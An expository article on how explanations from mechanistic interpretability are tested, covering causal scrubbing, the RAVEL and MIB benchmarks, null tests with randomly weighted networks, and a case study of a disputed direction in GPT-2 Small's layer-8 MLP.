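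Miller and colleagues found that scores for this circuit and others were highly sensitive to such choices. They do not recommend one correct ablation, because the task the circuit must perform depends on the ablation used. A high score therefore supports the claim that the circuit's components are enough when the rest of the model is ablated in a particular way, but it does not establish that the rest of the model does nothing in ordinary runs.

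### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tests a whole explanation at once. It treats the explanation as a list of replacements that should make no difference, then makes as many of them as possible in a single run.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D reports whether at least one check succeeded. The third number and another component, C, supposedly have no importance. The procedure works backwards from the output:

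1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which D should be true.
2. For D, pick any other input that also makes D true, say (2, 9, 1). Here A should be false and B true.
3. For A, pick an input whose first number is 3 or less, say (1, 8, 5). For B, pick one whose second number is above 3, say (7, 4, 0).
4. Compute A with a first number of 1 and B with a second number of 4. Take every input that supposedly doesn't matter, including the output of C, from random examples.
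5. Run the rest of the network on these values, repeat with many reference inputs, and compare the average loss with that of the original network.

If the explanation is right, D still comes out true, even though almost nothing in the run now comes from the reference input. Redwood Research takes replacements from real runs instead of using zeros or means because the claim under test is usually that a component carries no relevant information, not that the network could work without it. A value from a random real run keeps the component within its usual range and breaks only its connection to the current input.

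Causal scrubbing scores an explanation by the percentage of the network's performance it recovers, where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss after the correct answers are shuffled. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research's explanation of which heads do what recovered 84–88% when it included only some of the details and 72% when it included all of them. The 72% score corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 a model would get by ignoring its input and always predicting the overall frequency of balanced strings.

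The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by predicting "B" after "A B … A". The usual explanation is that the head attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token there. In a two-layer model, this explanation recovered only 35% of performance. Revising it so that the head compares three consecutive tokens, and adding several other paths, raised the figure to 86%. The method was useful here because it showed how much the usual explanation left out and helped to find the missing parts.

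A false explanation can also pass scrubbing. Redwood Research describes a model in which some heads promote an answer and others suppress it, like the heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the correct name's score. If an explanation leaves out the suppressing heads, scrubbing randomises them and so improves performance, which can hide the explanation's other errors. Randomising can also reduce noise. If two error terms are always equal, and each is 1 or −1, their sum is 2 or −2, with a mean square of 4. If scrubbing draws them from separate inputs, they sometimes cancel, and the mean square falls to 2.

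Averaging over inputs can also hide flaws in an explanation. Suppose a network should output a + b, where b is 1 or −1 with equal probability, but always outputs a + b + 2. Its average error is 2. To test the false explanation that the network ignores b, scrubbing replaces b with 1 or −1 at random. The error becomes 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2. The explanation recovers 100% of performance, even though half of the outputs have changed. Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs for each input would show that the explanation is false.

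Scrubbing also fails to settle the central example of the dispute, the three-neuron network. One explanation of this network is that the disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, carries x and the rest of the state doesn't matter. To test it, scrubbing keeps the value along that direction and takes the rest of the state from an input x′. This gives the familiar patched state, and the output is always x. The explanation therefore scores 100%, as does the rival explanation that only the third neuron matters.

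Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method's main contribution had been negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris now thinks that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that researchers should judge methods by their performance on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of several toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic. Both could be right, since a strict test may be most useful where complete explanations are possible.

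### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A patch can change other information along with the intended variable. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and others published in 2024, tests for this using facts about entities such as cities. Suppose the base prompt is about Paris and the source prompt is about Tokyo. If a subspace carries only the continent, patching it should make the model place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French.

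RAVEL scores each method on cause, which is how often the patch gives the target attribute the source's value, and isolation, which is how often other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. Patching the whole state at a site that holds everything about the city would score close to 100% for cause and 0% for isolation, while a patch that did nothing would score the reverse. Both would average about 50%, so a method must change the target attribute and preserve the others to score well. In the original study of a Llama 2 model, the best method was a version of DAS trained to do both.

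On RAVEL, a learned part of the state can legitimately do better than the whole state, because the whole state cannot separate two attributes. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction on RAVEL's city-to-language facts in Llama-3.2-3B, and on all 100 test pairs it moved the output further than patching the whole state just before the output. Neither RAVEL's scores nor IIA would show this, because they do not measure the size of the effect.

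Isolation also doesn't rule out dormant pathways. If a direction combines a disconnected direction that varies only with name order and a dormant one that affects only the choice between the names, patching the combined direction may leave every other attribute unchanged. The test is most useful for showing that a subspace is specific to one variable once there is other evidence that the network uses the subspace.

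### Benchmarks and networks with known mechanisms

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and others released in 2025, compares methods on a shared set of tasks and models. One part tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they find subspaces that carry a given variable. The tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B.

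For circuits, MIB measures the fraction f of the model's performance that a circuit keeps, over a range of circuit sizes, and reports two summaries. The first rewards a larger f, which suits a researcher who wants the components that help most. The second measures the distance of f from 1, which suits a researcher who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour. A circuit that keeps 120% of the performance, perhaps because it leaves out opposing heads, scores higher on the first summary and is penalised by 0.2 on the second.

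For variables, MIB uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). DAS did best in the original comparison, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the state. Later in 2025, entrants in a public competition based on MIB improved the circuit results by combining methods, and improved the variable results by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps. The improvement on variables is harder to interpret, because flexible maps can reach a high IIA even in networks that fit several incompatible algorithms or have random weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB all include whole-state patching as a baseline, so researchers could use that baseline to check for inflated effects without running new experiments.

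For most of MIB, nobody knows the models' true mechanisms, so explanations can't be checked against them. Researchers have therefore built networks whose mechanisms they know. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, translates a short program into a transformer's weights. The mechanism is certain, but the weights look very different from those that training produces. As a compromise, InterpBench offers semi-synthetic models, which are small transformers trained to follow a chosen algorithm. The training rewards them when patches have the effects that the algorithm predicts and penalises any influence from components outside the intended circuit. MIB includes one of these models.

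InterpBench establishes its models' mechanisms only through interventions on whole components, so patching all of a component outside the circuit should have no effect. Such a component could still contain a disconnected direction and a dormant one, and DAS could mix them. Searching these components for the algorithm's variables would be a good experiment, because any apparent success would be false by construction.

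Methods that work in an artificial network do not always work in language models. Liu and Chen first tested their detectors for interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism on a small network with ten classes. Grant and colleagues' procedure had an AUROC of 0.87 there but gave inconsistent results on pathways planted in language models. Hidden-Pathway Contribution had an AUROC of 0.94 in the small network but fell to chance on some of the harder planted pathways. Failure in a network with a known mechanism is therefore strong evidence against a method, while success is a reason to test it on a harder case.

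### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a worse version of this problem, because correcting for multiple tests would remove only some of its false discoveries.

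The paper proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate. A researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure an error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

IIA fits this form exactly. The questions are patches, the error is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match, and IIA is 1 − L. If several explanations have the same lowest error, the researcher should report all of them. If some explanations answer every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce their number, as the intervention on A did in the two-node example.

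Part of the dispute over subspaces is about which questions, in this sense, are the right ones. The framework does not settle that, but researchers who use it are supposed to state their choice, so that readers can tell a disagreement about questions from one about results.

To guard against chance findings, the paper recommends running the same analysis on B networks that lack the supposed mechanism, usually copies with random weights. If T is the score, the estimated p-value is

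p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest p with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), so a researcher needs at least 19 to reach 0.05. The random networks can keep some trained parts, such as the word embeddings, depending on what the researcher wants to rule out. Other options are to shuffle the labels, rotate the states at random or use a partly trained version of the same model.

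The paper applies the test to three probing results, with 100 random networks each time:

| Probe | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech, BERT | Layers do much better, especially the middle ones | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
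| Location of named places, Pythia-160m | Every layer does much better | The last layers are significantly better |

The place names are the most informative case. The random copies of Pythia kept the trained word embeddings, and a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore present before the first layer. The random layers lowered the explained variation to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

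The probe's accuracy in the sentiment result is no evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT's states. A random network also gives different words different states, so a probe can learn from them that "terrible" tends to occur in bad reviews. BERT's states may still contain information about sentiment, because the comparison with a random network only tests whether training put it there.

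The paper also says that no dead-salmon results can remain if the null networks are fully random. This is slightly too strong, because a test at the 5% level still lets through up to 5% of random networks. The test also does not distinguish between explanations that all beat the null. For example, both directions in the three-neuron network would pass if random networks usually failed.

### Testing the layer-8 direction

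Several of the tests already have results for the claim that the direction Makelov and colleagues learned in GPT-2 Small's layer-8 MLP encodes name position.

| Test | Result | Do both sides accept the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Do ordinary states differ along it by name order? | Yes, mostly along its nullspace part | Yes, for information but not for use |
| Does patching it shift the logits on new prompts? | Yes, it removes 46.7% of the logit difference | Wu and colleagues distrust the ratio |
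| Does patching it change the answer? | Rarely, with an IIA of about 4% | Both report it, but Makelov and colleagues think it too strict for one component |
| Does patching the whole hidden state have a similar effect? | No, it slightly favours the original answer | They accept the measurement but disagree about the unit |
| Does the effect survive the rowspace test? | Mostly not, as it falls to 13.5% | No |
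| Does it beat an MLP with random weights? | No, the random MLP gave a larger effect | Probably, since both sides have used random controls |

If "encodes" means only that the direction carries the information, the claim is true, but it would also be true of many other directions in that layer. Intervening on the direction can also shift the model's preference between the names, though seldom enough to change the answer.

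The claim that GPT-2 Small uses the direction has much weaker support. Whole-state patching comes closest to testing ordinary use, and it shows no sign that the MLP passes on the name order. A single negative result can't rule out that the MLP contributes in combination with other parts of the layer, but the route test would also check for this.

The direction is not the only route for the position signal, since the residual stream also carries it past the MLP. An IIA of 4% means the network almost never gives the answer that an algorithm storing name position there would give.

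Causal scrubbing might give a misleadingly good result for the explanation that only this direction matters within the MLP. Patching the whole hidden state from a prompt with the opposite name order raises the logit difference by 8%, while patching the direction alone lowers it by 47%. If the effects of the parts roughly add up, patching everything in the MLP except the direction should raise it by about 55%. Scrubbing would draw the rest of the hidden state from random prompts, about half of which have the opposite order, so the scrubbed model would tend to favour the correct name more strongly than the original does. Scored by average loss, the explanation could recover more than 100% of performance. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt would reveal the change.

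The random MLP is the most promising basis for agreement because it avoids the disputed rowspace test. So far, however, this null test has used only one random layer, which scored higher than the trained layer, giving p = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1. Even if 19 more random layers all scored lower than the trained one, p would be 2/21, or about 0.10. To make the test acceptable to both sides, researchers could fix the prompts and search procedure in advance, use a few dozen random layers, and report IIA and the change in logits separately instead of as a ratio. If the trained layer then scored clearly higher than the random ones, Makelov and colleagues would have to explain what training had added there. If it did not, the direction would not be evidence that GPT-2 Small had learned to store name position in that layer, whichever side is right about the word "illusion".
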